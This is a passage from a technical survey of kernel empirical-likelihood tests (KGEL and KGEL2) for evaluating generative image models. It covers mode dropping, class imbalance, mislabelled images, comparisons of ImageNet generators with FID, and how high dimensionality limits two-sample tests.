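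This experiment is favourable to the method in two respects. First, the pretend generators output real photographs, so they differ from the test set almost only in the missing classes. A real generator also makes images with slightly wrong features, and the same weights have to compensate for those errors. Second, the missing classes are broad categories such as ships and frogs, which a linear function of the features can separate fairly well. A swarm of butterflies is closer to other butterflies than a frog is to a ship, so it would probably be harder to separate.

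Another reason a test of averages detects missing classes easily is that removing a class usually shifts the average of many features. But if a generator made all ten classes in the right proportions and pulled every image's features 10% of the way toward its class average, the overall averages would stay the same. Equal weights would then nearly satisfy the moment condition, and the mean test would miss the loss of variety.

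## Conditions that cover the whole distribution and the labels

The mean test misses any loss of variety that leaves the average features unchanged. Ravuri and colleagues address this by changing the moment conditions. Their Kernel Generalized Empirical Likelihood (KGEL) test still reweights the real images as little as possible, but the reweighted images must match the model's images in average similarity to a set of witness points. Mean-embedding tests compare these same average similarities.

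### Matching similarities instead of features

Call the witness points t₁ to t_W, and let f(x) be the features of image x. KGEL uses exponential tilting, so it looks for nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and

minimize KL(P_π ‖ P̂), subject to Σ πᵢ k(f(xᵢ), f(tⱼ)) = average of k(f(y), f(tⱼ)) over the model's images y, for every witness point tⱼ.

The kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(aᵀb / d)

where d is the number of features. Writing u for aᵀb/d, the exponential expands to 1 + u + u²/2 + u³/6 and so on. The average similarity to a witness point therefore depends on averages of products of any number of features, while KID's cubic kernel stops at three.

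The average similarity to a witness point t is (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2 for the coin and exp(t²/2) for the normal distribution. At t = 1 these are 1.543 and 1.649, so a single witness point is enough to distinguish the two distributions. At t = 0.1 they are 1.00500 and 1.00501, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of millions of draws. When aᵀb/d is small, the kernel is nearly linear and KGEL behaves much like a test of means.

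The weights also respond to differences in spread. Suppose the reference sample has five images with values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, and the model makes only −1, 0 and 1, equally often. Both averages are 0, so the mean test leaves every weight at 0.20 and detects no difference. With witness points at −1 and 1, the average similarity is 2.32 for the real images and 1.36 for the model's. The KGEL weights are then 0.02, 0.25, 0.47, 0.25 and 0.02, in the same order as the images. The two images that the model never makes lose over 90% of their weight. The other three should get a third each, but two conditions are too few to determine those weights.

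The dual problem replaces 10,000 unknown weights with one short vector λ, but it works only if the conditions are linear in the weights. KGEL's conditions are linear because each similarity k(f(xᵢ), f(tⱼ)) is a fixed number that the researcher computes before the search begins. A condition that the MMD between the reweighted real images and the generated ones be 0 would not be linear. The MMD formula contains the average similarity between pairs of real images, which becomes Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢπⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) after reweighting and so multiplies weights by each other. The condition would also be impossible to meet, because with a characteristic kernel the MMD between two weighted sets of images is 0 only if the sets are identical, and reweighting the real images does not change the images themselves.

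Two different distributions can match at a particular witness point, as the coin and the normal distribution do at 0.885 with a Gaussian kernel. Chwialkowski and colleagues showed that such coincidences have probability zero if the researcher draws the witness points at random from a continuous distribution and the kernel is characteristic and smooth enough. Ravuri and colleagues use real images as witness points, which doesn't strictly meet this requirement, but they point out that adding a little Gaussian noise would fix this and make no practical difference to the solution. The guarantee applies to the exact distributions, though, and a difference as small as the one at t = 0.1 can't be detected in practice.

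Unlike the mean test's weights, KGEL's change if we rescale the features, because doubling every feature quadruples aᵀb/d.

### Dropped classes and the number of witness points

Ravuri and colleagues repeated their mode-dropping experiment with KGEL. This time the pretend generator started with 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 4,000 per class. They drew the witness points from the other 10,000. The table gives the Hellinger distance from the correct class proportions, so lower is better.

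| Method | 0 missing | 2 missing | 4 missing | 6 missing | 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.606 | 0.744 |
| Improved recall | 0.017 | 0.307 | 0.436 | 0.570 | 0.614 |
| Coverage | 0.001 | 0.170 | 0.304 | 0.423 | 0.481 |
| KGEL, 64 witness points | 0.006 | 0.197 | 0.319 | 0.389 | 0.358 |
| KGEL, 256 witness points | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.270 | 0.349 | 0.321 |
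| KGEL, 1,024 witness points | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.273 |
| KGEL, 2,048 witness points | 0.012 | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| KGEL, 1,024 CelebA faces | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.250 | 0.323 | 0.286 |

With 1,024 witness points, KGEL's error was 14% below coverage's when two classes were missing and 43% below it when eight were. The mean test's errors on Pool3 features were slightly lower than KGEL's with two, four and six missing classes, and KGEL was clearly better only with eight, where its error was 0.273 and the mean test's was 0.367. The mean test's simulated generator had 5,000 images per class, so the small differences may not mean much.

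Ravuri and colleagues also left classes out when sampling from StyleGAN2-ADA, so the weights had to be computed with generated images rather than photographs. KGEL's errors hardly changed for two to six missing classes and rose to 0.341 for eight, compared with 0.482 for coverage. The improved recall metric did slightly worse than equal weights with two and six classes missing. StyleGAN2-ADA is a very good CIFAR-10 generator, with an FID of 2.42, so these results don't show how KGEL would do with a poor one.

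Recall has the same problem on artificial data. *CADMA* (2026) gradually moves generated points from six clusters into a seventh, and several existing methods still give high recall after a large share has moved. Räisä and colleagues ran a similar check with ten clusters, but required only that a diversity score fall as clusters disappear. Ravuri and colleagues set a harder task for KGEL, which must recover the correct share of every class.

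The results also depend on the number of witness points. With 64, the conditions constrain the weights only loosely, as in the example with five images. With 2,048, the weights of 10,000 images must meet 2,048 conditions, and some of the adjustment probably fits chance differences, since the error also rises when no classes are missing. Ravuri and colleagues recommend about 1,000 witness points for a test set of about 10,000 images. They found that 1,024 worked best in the same experiment they use to compare KGEL with its rivals, so KGEL's lead may be partly due to this choice. If KGEL had used 64 or 2,048 points, coverage would have been more accurate than KGEL with two or four missing classes, though in one case only slightly.

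The source of the witness points matters less. Ravuri and colleagues got the best results with a separate part of the same collection, but replacing the CIFAR-10 images with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, raised the error by only 3% to 6% when classes were missing. They call this curious, but it fits the theory, under which witness points can come from almost any continuous distribution. A face can serve as a witness point for ships and frogs without resembling either, as long as its average similarity to ships differs from its average similarity to frogs.

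### Two groups in the wrong proportion

A generator is more likely to make too few images of a class than to drop the class entirely. To test this case, Ravuri and colleagues used their two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes and varied the first group's share of the pretend generator's images. The table again gives the Hellinger distance from the correct class proportions.

| True share of first group | Equal weights | Improved recall | Coverage | KGEL | KGEL, CelebA faces |
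|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.302 | 0.281 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| 30% | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 70% | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.132 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.130 |

Recall and coverage, which discard most information about proportions, did little better than equal weights. If all of the error lay in the split between the two groups, then at a true share of 30%, KGEL's error would correspond to an estimate of about 36% and recall's to about 48%, which is nearly an even split. At a true share of 10%, KGEL's estimate would be about 22% and coverage's about 44%. So KGEL detects the imbalance and its direction, but it may understate its severity.

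Ravuri and colleagues report that the second-best method was 29% to 212% worse than KGEL whenever the shares were unequal. For the four unequal shares in the table, it was 124% to 205% worse. The 29% probably comes from the most extreme shares, where one group is absent and the experiment amounts to dropping five classes.

Their abstract also gives the figure "up to 60% better" than metrics such as improved precision and recall. This figure describes how accurately the tests predict the degree of mode dropping and imbalance, not their statistical power or image quality. Based on the tables, KGEL's error is 45% to 55% lower than improved recall's when classes are missing, and 60% to 71% lower when the groups are unbalanced.

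As with the mean test, KGEL receives no labels in either experiment, and the researchers use them only to check its answer.

Neither experiment includes the case the kernel is meant to handle, where the distributions differ but their average features agree. Missing and rare classes both change the averages, so the mean test might have measured the imbalance just as well, but Ravuri and colleagues don't report its results for these experiments. A controlled experiment that reduced the variation within each class but kept the averages the same would be better evidence of what the witness points add.

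### Comparing images together with their labels

KGEL can also detect a generator that ignores the requested class if we multiply the image kernel by a label kernel:

k((x, l), (t, l′)) = exp(f(x)ᵀf(t) / d) × (1 if l = l′, otherwise 0)

Here l is the label of image x and l′ is the label of witness point t. An image now counts toward a witness point only if the two have the same label. For a witness point labelled "cat", the average depends on how many images have the label "cat" and how similar those images are to the witness point.

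Suppose half of the real images are cats, with features (1, 0), and half are dogs, with features (0, 1). A model generates perfect images of cats and dogs in equal numbers but swaps all the labels. With d = 2, the image kernel is exp(0.5), or about 1.649, for two images of the same kind of animal and 1 for a cat and a dog.

- **Without labels**, the average similarity to a cat is 0.5 × 1.649 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.324 for both the real images and the model's, because the pooled images are identical.
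- **With labels**, the average similarity to a cat labelled "cat" is 0.5 × 1.649 = 0.824 for the real images. For the model it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, since every image it labels "cat" is a dog.

No reweighting of the real images can match the model's averages at both witness points. It would take a total weight of 0.303 on the cats to match the cat witness point and 0.303 on the dogs to match the dog witness point, but the weights must add up to 1. Reweighting also fails if the model gets only a few labels wrong. The averages of the correctly labelled real images at the two witness points add up to 1.649 under any weighting, and any wrong label lowers the model's total.

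The problem has a solution if we weight the model's images and require the weighted images to match the real ones. If 30% of the labels in each class are wrong, the only solution gives the mislabelled images a weight of 0 and splits the total equally among the rest. Each image's weight then shows whether its label is wrong. Ravuri and colleagues also put the weights on the model's images in their experiment with wrong labels.

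Exact label matching works better with ten classes than with 1,000. If the classes are equally common, one CIFAR-10 image in ten has the same label as a given witness point, but only one ImageNet image in a thousand does. The label-match kernel also treats the wrong breed of dog as no better a match than a coffee mug. For ImageNet, Ravuri and colleagues use the hierarchy of its labels, in which the path to "border collie" runs through organism, animal, vertebrate, mammal, placental, carnivore, canine, dog, working dog and shepherd dog. They compare two labels with the Smith–Waterman score, a method for comparing strings. Without a penalty for gaps, it counts the categories that the two paths share, in order. A border collie and a golden retriever share at least the eight categories from organism to dog, so the kernel gives them a much higher similarity than a border collie and a coffee mug.

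### Corrupted labels

Ravuri and colleagues tried the label-match kernel on 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 10% to 60% of the labels changed. They compared these images with the test set, put the weights on the training images, and checked how well the weights separated correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones.

They measured this with the area under a precision-recall curve. Here precision and recall describe the detector, not the generator. Precision is the share of selected images that have correct labels, and recall is the share of correctly labelled images that the detector selects. Random guessing would give an area of about 0.7 when 30% of the labels are wrong, and about 0.4 when 60% are.

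The researchers compared KGEL with improved precision and density. Because neither of these scores uses labels, they ran each one ten times, once per class, so that, for example, images labelled "cat" were compared only with real cats. For improved precision, they varied the number of neighbours, k, to draw a curve. For density, they first used k = 3, following the usual rule based on expected coverage, and then k = 100, which gave better results. KGEL ran once for all ten classes and outperformed improved precision and both versions of density.

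The win over these two scores is fair, since the researchers tuned density using the right answers. But the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which could check each label directly and is probably where anyone looking for mislabelled images would start. The corrupted images are also real photographs, whereas a generator that confuses cats with dogs may make animals that look like something in between, which would be harder to sort.

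### Later uses

Recio-Armengol, Ahmed and Bowles (2025), in *Train on classical, deploy on quantum*, used KGEL to evaluate generative models that run on quantum circuits and produce bit strings. Researchers believe that sampling from large circuits of this kind is too hard for an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer can estimate certain averages over the circuit's output, including the average similarity to a witness point. KGEL needs only these average similarities from the model, so Recio-Armengol and colleagues could evaluate a circuit that models 784-pixel images of handwritten digits without sampling from it. The *IQPopt* software, which Armengol and Bowles (2025) built for training such circuits, includes the test.

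Their version used a Gaussian kernel and compared raw bits rather than features from a pretrained network. On a small dataset made from eight patterns of 16 bits, they added up the weights by pattern and found that a restricted Boltzmann machine, a classical model included for comparison, produced one pattern too often. Its samples showed the same excess. For the handwritten digits they used ten witness points, one per digit, and the weights did not suggest that the circuit badly underrepresented any digit. With only ten conditions, though, this is more a check of the mix of digits than a test of the whole distribution.

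KGEL was least useful for the models that most needed diagnosis. On 484-bit data from a quantum processor, the solver found no weights for one of the classical models. On simulated data with 1,000 bits, it found none for any model. Recio-Armengol and colleagues think this was probably because no model came close enough to the real distribution. They had to rely instead on MMD and comparisons of correlations between bits.

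Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, doubt that hypothesis tests are the right tool for generative models, since all the models are wrong and enough data will always lead to a rejection. They think it is more useful to ask how a model fails, and they estimate a number for each image x:

r(x) = p(x) / (½p(x) + ½q(x))

This ratio is 1 where the real distribution p and the model's distribution q agree, near 2 for real images that the model almost never makes, and near 0 for generated images that don't occur in reality. KGEL's weights contain similar information, because n times the weight of a real image estimates q(x)/p(x), and r = 2/(1 + q/p). For the earlier model that made 80% cats, q/p was 1.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs, so r would be 0.77 for cats and 1.43 for dogs. For a model that never made dogs, r would be 2 for every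 dog.

The ratio stays between 0 and 2 even if the two distributions don't overlap, a case in which KGEL may have no solution. But estimating the ratio requires training a neural network, and Xu and colleagues found estimation errors even for two one-dimensional normal distributions.

Ravuri and colleagues would like to extend their tests to generators that take text prompts. The label-match kernel wouldn't work there, because hardly any two images have the same prompt. A kernel based on the distance between prompts' numerical representations would be a natural replacement, but a theorem by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, suggests that this would fail too. The theorem concerns the MMD between two joint distributions of outputs and conditions, such as images and prompts, computed with the product of a kernel for outputs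 and a kernel for conditions. When conditions have many dimensions, any two random ones are about equally far apart, so the kernel for conditions is nearly constant. The joint MMD then approaches a constant times the MMD between the outputs alone. In one of the paper's examples, the joint test rejected no more often than its false-alarm rate once the condition had 200 dimensions.

A generator that ignored its prompts but produced the right overall mix of images would therefore pass such a test. KGEL isn't an MMD test, but a product kernel would give its conditions the same weakness. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two output distributions for each condition and then averaging over conditions. Real data usually contain only one output per condition, so the researchers train additional generators to supply the rest.

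## Weights on both samples

The tests so far weight only one sample, usually the real images, and use only the averages of the model's images. They can't identify which generated images are bad, and they can give misleading weights to the real images when some generated images are bad.

The ten real images from before are five cats with a feature value of 1 and five dogs with a value of 0. If a generator makes five dogs, four cats and one garbled picture with a value of 3, its images average 0.7, and exponential tilting gives each real cat a weight of 0.14 and each real dog 0.06. A researcher would conclude from these weights that the model makes too many cats, although it makes more dogs than cats. If the garbled picture had a value of 7, the average would be 1.1. No weighted average of zeros and ones can exceed 1, so a single bad image would leave the problem without a solution.

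KGEL's exponential kernel makes this worse, because doubling an image's features squares its similarity to every witness point.

One way around the problem is to add two artificial data points, which stretch the convex hull without moving the sample's mean. *Empirical Likelihood Weighted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2020) does this, following Emerson and Owen. *Empirical likelihood on the full parameter space* (2013) describes a version that replaces the hull constraint with a penalty on the distance. Both methods give a finite answer, but neither helps much with diagnosis, because no one can inspect an artificial point as an image and the penalty isn't a weight on any particular image.

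Putting the weights on the generated images and matching their weighted average to the average of the real images, as in the experiment with wrong labels, would flag the garbled picture. But the test would then use only the average of the real images, and real images unlike anything the model makes could shift that average so far that no weighting of the generated images matches it.

### Meeting in the middle

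Ravuri and colleagues instead put weights on both samples. Let πᵢ be the weight of real image xᵢ and ρⱼ the weight of generated image yⱼ. With exponential tilting, the problem is to

minimize KL(P_π ‖ P̂) + KL(Q_ρ ‖ Q̂), subject to Σ πᵢ f(xᵢ) = Σ ρⱼ f(yⱼ),

where P̂ and Q̂ are the two samples with equal weights, and each set of weights is nonnegative and adds up to 1. They call this test GEL2. KGEL2 is the version in which f(x) is the list of an image's similarities to the witness points. The idea of two weight vectors is older, and *Multivariate two-sample extended empirical likelihood* (2013) sets it out for the difference between two means.

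When the garbled picture has a value of 7, the two-sample problem has a solution. Each generated dog gets a weight of 0.119, each generated cat 0.095, and the garbled picture 0.025, down from 0.1. The weights on the real images barely change, to 0.111 for each cat and 0.089 for each dog. The generated sample scores 1.05 and the real sample 1.006, where 1 is ideal, which correctly indicates that most of the problem is in the generated images. If the garbled picture's value were 100, its weight would fall to about 0.0008.

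A two-sample test understates differences because it adjusts the weights on both samples, whereas a one-sample test adjusts only the real one. Suppose the model makes 80% cats and 20% dogs, with nothing garbled. A one-sample test raises the real cats' total weight from 0.5 to 0.8. A two-sample test raises it to 2/3 and lowers the generated cats' total from 0.8 to 2/3. With empirical likelihood, both totals would be 0.65. The score for the real images is 1.06, compared with 1.21 in the one-sample test. The two tests' scores are on different scales, so a two-sample score of 1.2 is not a better result than a one-sample score of 1.7. When the differences are small, each sample moves about half as far as in a one-sample test, and its divergence is about a quarter as large.

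If there were enough conditions to determine the whole distribution, exponential tilting would reweight both samples to a distribution proportional to √(*p* × *q*), where *p* is the real distribution and *q* the model's. This is zero wherever *p* or *q* is zero, so real images of a kind the model never makes would lose all their weight, as would generated images of a kind that doesn't occur in the data.

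### One tilting problem over pairs

A change of variables turns the two-sample problem into a one-sample one. Pair every real image with every generated image, and treat the difference between their features as a single observation:

dᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ) − f(yⱼ)

Now put a weight on each pair, starting from equal weights, and tilt until the average difference is 0. As in any tilting problem, the solution is exponential:

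weight of pair (i, j) ∝ exp(λᵀdᵢⱼ) = exp(λᵀf(xᵢ)) × exp(−λᵀf(yⱼ))

The weight of each pair is the product of one factor for the real image and one for the generated image. Rescaling the factors to sum to 1 within each sample gives π and ρ, and the divergence over pairs is the sum of the divergences for π and ρ. The same vector λ appears in both with opposite signs, so a direction in feature space that raises the weights of real images lowers those of generated images.

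With 10,000 images in each sample there are 100 million pairs, but nobody has to list them, because the sum over pairs is a product of two ordinary sums. The vector λ is the one that minimizes

log( (1/n) Σ exp(λᵀf(xᵢ)) ) + log( (1/M) Σ exp(−λᵀf(yⱼ)) )

for n real and M generated images. Newton's method works here as it does for one sample. Ravuri and colleagues give the cost as proportional to the number of images and to the cube of the number of conditions, so going from 256 witness points to 1,024 would take about 64 times as long.

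A solution exists only if some reweighting of the pairs brings their average difference to 0, which is possible exactly when the convex hulls of the two samples share a point. In the garbled example, the real images span the interval from 0 to 1 and the generated ones the interval from 0 to 7, so the hulls overlap even though the generated average is outside the real interval. Empirical likelihood needs slightly more than a shared point because every weight has to be positive. According to Ravuri and colleagues, the hulls fail to meet only for particularly poor generators, for which the weights of individual images would be of little use anyway.

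### What a weight of zero means

A weight of zero marks a real image that the model can't represent or a generated image that the data don't support. For example, if the model generates only cats, all the real dogs get weight zero and the generated cats keep equal weights. The scores are then 2 for the real sample and 1 for the generated sample.

A generated image can have zero weight and still look good, because the weight depends on whether the data contain images like it. A low but nonzero weight can also mean that the model makes too many images of an ordinary kind. In the model with 80% cats, each generated cat keeps 83% of its original weight, although nothing is wrong with the individual images.

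As in the one-sample case, a reported zero may be a tiny weight after rounding, so counts of zeros depend partly on numerical precision.

### Butterflies that two generators missed

Ravuri and colleagues used KGEL2 to compare BigGAN-deep with the Cascaded Diffusion Model (CDM) within individual ImageNet classes. CDM first generates a small image and then enlarges it with further diffusion models. For each class, they took the real training images and an equal number of generated ones, about 1,300 of each. They used Pool3 features and 256 witness points from ImageNetV2, which has about ten images per class, so at least 240 or so of the witness points must have come from other classes.

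The real monarch butterfly images with zero weight showed the gaps mentioned earlier. Both models missed swarms, and BigGAN-deep also missed butterflies that fill much of the frame. The generated images with zero weight were the butterflies least like the real ones. Accuracy by class, which Ravuri and Vinyals had used earlier, could show that a generator had trouble with a class, but not which pictures within it were missing.

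*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), which introduced the Ablated Diffusion Model (ADM), had already compared samples from ADM and BigGAN-deep by eye and noted that BigGAN-deep's lacked zoomed-in ostrich heads, single flamingos and tench without a person holding them. With weights, a researcher can get a similar list for every class without first looking through thousands of images. But someone still has to look at the zero-weight images and decide what they have in common, as Ravuri and colleagues did when they supplied the description "swarms".

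To check the weights on the generated images, they selected the 50 lowest-weight images in each of the 1,000 classes and computed the Inception Score of those 50,000 images.

| Generator | Inception Score, ordinary sample | Inception Score, lowest-weight images |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 218.1 | 88.37 |
| CDM | 166.2 | 36.82 |

The scores fell by 59% for BigGAN-deep and 78% for the CDM, so the lowest-weight images were much harder for the Inception network to classify confidently. The CDM's larger fall fits research findings on GANs and unguided diffusion models, since BigGAN-deep's images tend to be typical of their class even when they lack variety.

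This is good evidence that the weights pick out unusual images, but weaker evidence that they pick out bad ones. The weights were computed from features of the Inception network, which also produced the score, so any peculiarity of that network would affect both. The 4% of images with the lowest weights will be less typical than the rest in almost any collection. Real photographs with low weights would probably have a lower Inception Score too, and without that score it is hard to say how much of the fall comes from defects in the generated images.

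### Turning up truncation and guidance

The second study used the label-kernel version of KGEL2 with 1,000 witness points from ImageNetV2, balanced across the classes. Ravuri and colleagues varied BigGAN-deep's truncation threshold from 1.0 down to 0.2, and ADM's classifier guidance from 0 to 10. At each setting, they counted the real images that received zero weight.

For BigGAN-deep, the count rose from 14 at a threshold of 1.0 to 3,420 at 0.2. For ADM, the best setting was a guidance strength of 1.0, and stronger guidance raised the count to as many as 650. Both results would be expected if these controls work by reducing variety. The weights can also be used to identify which images were discarded.

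FID gives the same best setting for ADM. These are the figures from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* for ImageNet images 256 pixels square:

| Guidance strength | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10.0 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For a class-conditional model, classifier guidance of strength 1 corresponds to classifier-free guidance of strength 2. Chen's ZID score was also lowest at that classifier-free strength, on a different diffusion model.

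A low zero count doesn't prove good coverage, and it doesn't always match recall. BigGAN-deep at a threshold of 1.0 has a published recall of 0.28, slightly lower than ADM's 0.32 at guidance strength 10, so by recall the two cover about the same share of the real images. Yet ADM at strong guidance left hundreds of real images with zero weight, and BigGAN-deep left 14. Recall measures whether any generated image is close to a given real one. KGEL2 tests whether the real image must be removed for the averages to match, so an image with no close generated neighbour can keep its weight if its features balance those of other images.

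Recall also falls from 0.63 to 0.52 as soon as any guidance is applied, while the KGEL2 scores improve. With exponential tilting, guidance at strength 1.0 lowers the score for the real images from 1.244 to 1.188 and the score for the generated images from 1.255 to 1.185. One likely reason is that unguided ADM makes more images that are unlike real ones, and the real images' weights have to compensate for part of that mismatch.

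### Scores for eight settings of five generators

Ravuri and colleagues also scored ImageNet generators at 256 pixels square, including BigGAN-deep, ADM, the CDM, VQ-VAE-2 and VQGAN. The last two compress an image into a grid of discrete codes and use a second network to generate the codes one at a time. VQGAN's compressor is trained partly against a network that learns to tell reconstructed images from real ones, as in a GAN.

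In the table, EL stands for empirical likelihood and ET for exponential tilting. KGEL2 has two numbers, the first for the generated images and the second for the real images. A perfect score is 1.0.

| Images scored | KGEL, EL | KGEL, ET | KGEL2, EL | KGEL2, ET | Published FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 1.138 | 1.164 | 1.020 / 1.018 | 1.021 / 1.017 | n/a |
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 1.0 | 1.735 | 2.075 | 1.150 / 1.166 | 1.166 / 1.222 | 6.95 |
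| BigGAN-deep, threshold 0.6 | 2.316 | 3.017 | 1.224 / 1.271 | 1.260 / 1.404 | n/a |
| VQ-VAE-2 | ∞ | 40.55 | 2.933 / 2.730 | 5.851 / 5.723 | 31.11 |
| VQGAN, no rejection | 4.443 | 9.034 | 1.295 / 1.495 | 1.487 / 1.717 | about 16 (similar settings) |
| VQGAN, best 5% kept | 1.772 | 2.219 | 1.175 / 1.202 | 1.148 / 1.158 | 5.20 |
| ADM, no guidance | 2.035 | 2.994 | 1.180 / 1.208 | 1.255 / 1.244 | 10.94 |
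| ADM, guidance 1.0 | 1.786 | 2.289 | 1.155 / 1.151 | 1.185 / 1.188 | 4.59 |
| CDM | 1.857 | 2.467 | 1.161 / 1.166 | 1.210 / 1.204 | below BigGAN-deep's |

The FIDs for VQGAN come from *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020), which introduced the model. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2021) reports that CDM has a better FID than BigGAN-deep. The other FIDs are from the ADM paper.

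Every generator scored worse than real images on every test. The baseline is much closer to 1 for KGEL2 than for KGEL, as expected from the halfway adjustment. With exponential tilting, BigGAN-deep's divergence on the real images is 1.05 bits for KGEL and 0.29 bits for KGEL2, a ratio close to the four to one expected for small differences.

VQ-VAE-2 has an infinite KGEL score with empirical likelihood, which means that its average similarities were outside the convex hull of the real images, on its edge, or too near the edge for the solver to find weights. Exponential tilting found weights, but its score of 40.55 means they are as concentrated as if only one real image in 40 had any weight. With weights on both samples, VQ-VAE-2's scores are all finite but still by far the worst in the table.

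VQ-VAE-2's published recall is 0.57, about twice BigGAN-deep's, so the 40.55 should not be taken to mean that it can make only one-fortieth of ImageNet's variety. Its precision, however, is only 0.36. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) notes that the Inception network is very sensitive to the slight blur that the model's compression introduces. Compressing and reconstructing real photographs gave them an FID of about 10, instead of the expected 2 or so. A blur on every generated image moves all the averages at once, and a one-sample test can account for this only by reweighting the real images, as it did with the garbled cat.

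VQGAN's score on KGEL with exponential tilting improved from 9.034 to 2.219 when a classifier rejected 95% of its images. The two results also differ in how the model chose its codes, so rejection may not account for all of the improvement.

### How the ranking compares with FID

If the two KGEL2 divergences are added together, all four GEL columns give the same order for the last four places. ADM without guidance is fifth, followed by BigGAN-deep at the tighter threshold, VQGAN without rejection, and VQ-VAE-2. The three of these with published FID scores are in the same order by FID.

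The order of the top four models depends on the test. BigGAN-deep is first in both KGEL columns. By KGEL2, guided ADM is first with empirical likelihood, while VQGAN with rejection is first with exponential tilting but fourth with empirical likelihood. Ravuri and colleagues conclude that these three models perform similarly, which is a fair reading of differences this small. FID places guided ADM ahead of VQGAN with rejection, but its largest disagreement with KGEL is about BigGAN-deep, which is clearly last of the four by FID.

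Published FIDs are also an inexact standard for comparison. The ADM paper gives VQ-VAE-2 an FID of 31.11, while *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) gives it 38.1, a figure taken from Ravuri and Vinyals. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* notes that implementations may resize the training images differently, and that most rival models and their samples were unavailable, so it could only copy the reported numbers. BigGAN-deep's figures vary less, from 6.84 to 7.0, and real validation images scored 1.62.

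### Nothing newer than 2021

The generators in the table date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers now use them mainly as reference points. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026), for instance, lists guided ADM (FID 4.59) only in a table of background results from other model families.

The weights have had some use since then, mostly in the one-sample form and outside photography, as in the quantum-circuit work of Recio-Armengol and colleagues. The software by Recio-Armengol and Bowles can also compute KGEL from any generator's samples, but it puts weights only on the real data, so it can't flag individual generated images. Nobody appears to have published KGEL2 results for text-to-image systems or for the transformer-based diffusion models that followed ADM. The evidence that these weights find kinds of photograph missing from a real generator's output therefore comes from one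 paper's experiments with BigGAN-deep, the CDM and ADM.

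## Why image data strain these tests

Inception's Pool3 layer gives 2,048 numbers per image, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images. Most of the theory behind two-sample and empirical-likelihood tests assumes many observations and few numbers for each. Whether the extra numbers hurt a test depends largely on how many of them reflect the difference between real and generated images.

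### A difference in one direction

Ramdas and colleagues argued in 2015 that kernel tests had seemed to work well in high dimensions partly because the distributions in the experiments moved further apart as the dimension grew. They proposed a fairer comparison that holds the KL divergence between the two distributions fixed, and found that the power of kernel tests then fell steadily with dimension.

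Suppose real images have d independent standard normal features, and a generator matches their distribution except that one feature's mean is half a standard deviation too high. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.125 for any d. With 200 real and 200 generated images, a test of that feature alone would reject at level 0.05 more than 99% of the time.

A kernel test measures distances over all the features together. With a wide Gaussian kernel, MMD behaves much like the squared distance between the two samples' averages, minus the distance expected by chance. The shifted feature adds 0.25 to this distance, whatever the number of features, d. Chance differences in the other features add noise with a standard deviation of about √(8d)/n, where n is the number of images per sample. The noise is 0.04 for 10 features and 0.64 for 2,048, so the test's power is about 96% with 10 features,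 43% with 128 and 11% with 2,048. To keep the same power, n has to grow in proportion to √d.

A difference in a few directions can be hard to find even in ten dimensions. In *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, English and colleagues compared two ten-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians that differ only in how the first two coordinates vary together. With 500 samples per side for training and 500 for testing, the best of ten methods detected the difference 24% of the time. With 2,000 for each, the best detected it 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried a similar problem with 2,000 samples per side, increasing the number of dimensions. The version of their ZF2ST test that trains its network by ordinary regression was particularly robust, probably because a trained network can concentrate on the few coordinates that differ.

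General theory is even less encouraging. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English and colleagues compare two densities in d dimensions with smoothness s, roughly the number of times they can be differentiated. The smallest difference that any test can reliably detect shrinks with the number of images n as n^(−2s/(4s + d)). If s is 2 and d is 2,048, collecting 100 times as many images reduces it by less than 1%. If d were 20, it would fall by about half.

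These rates describe the worst case over all smooth differences, and they count every feature as a dimension. Images probably occupy a much smaller part of the feature space, since most combinations of 2,048 numbers don't correspond to any photograph. Cheng and Xie later proved that if the data lie on or near a surface of lower dimension, the number of samples a kernel test needs depends on that lower dimension. Their guarantee requires a kernel bandwidth that suits the surface and narrows as the sample grows, but the usual bandwidth, the median distance, doesn't narrow this way.

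### A difference in every direction

Extra dimensions help a test when the two distributions differ slightly in each one. Chen simulated two samples of 100 normal vectors each, one standard and the other with a standard deviation 1% smaller in every dimension. In 2,048 dimensions, a Gaussian-kernel test that uses both of his statistics, Z_W and Z_D, detected the difference with a power of 0.98. In 10 dimensions, the same test had a power of only 0.49, even though the standard deviation was 7% smaller.

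The squared length of each vector explains this result. In 2,048 dimensions, it averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and shrinking the vectors by 1% lowers the average by about 41. With 100 vectors per sample, the difference between the two samples' averages has a standard error of 9, so the shift is 4.5 standard errors. In 10 dimensions, the same shrinkage produces a shift of 0.3 standard errors.

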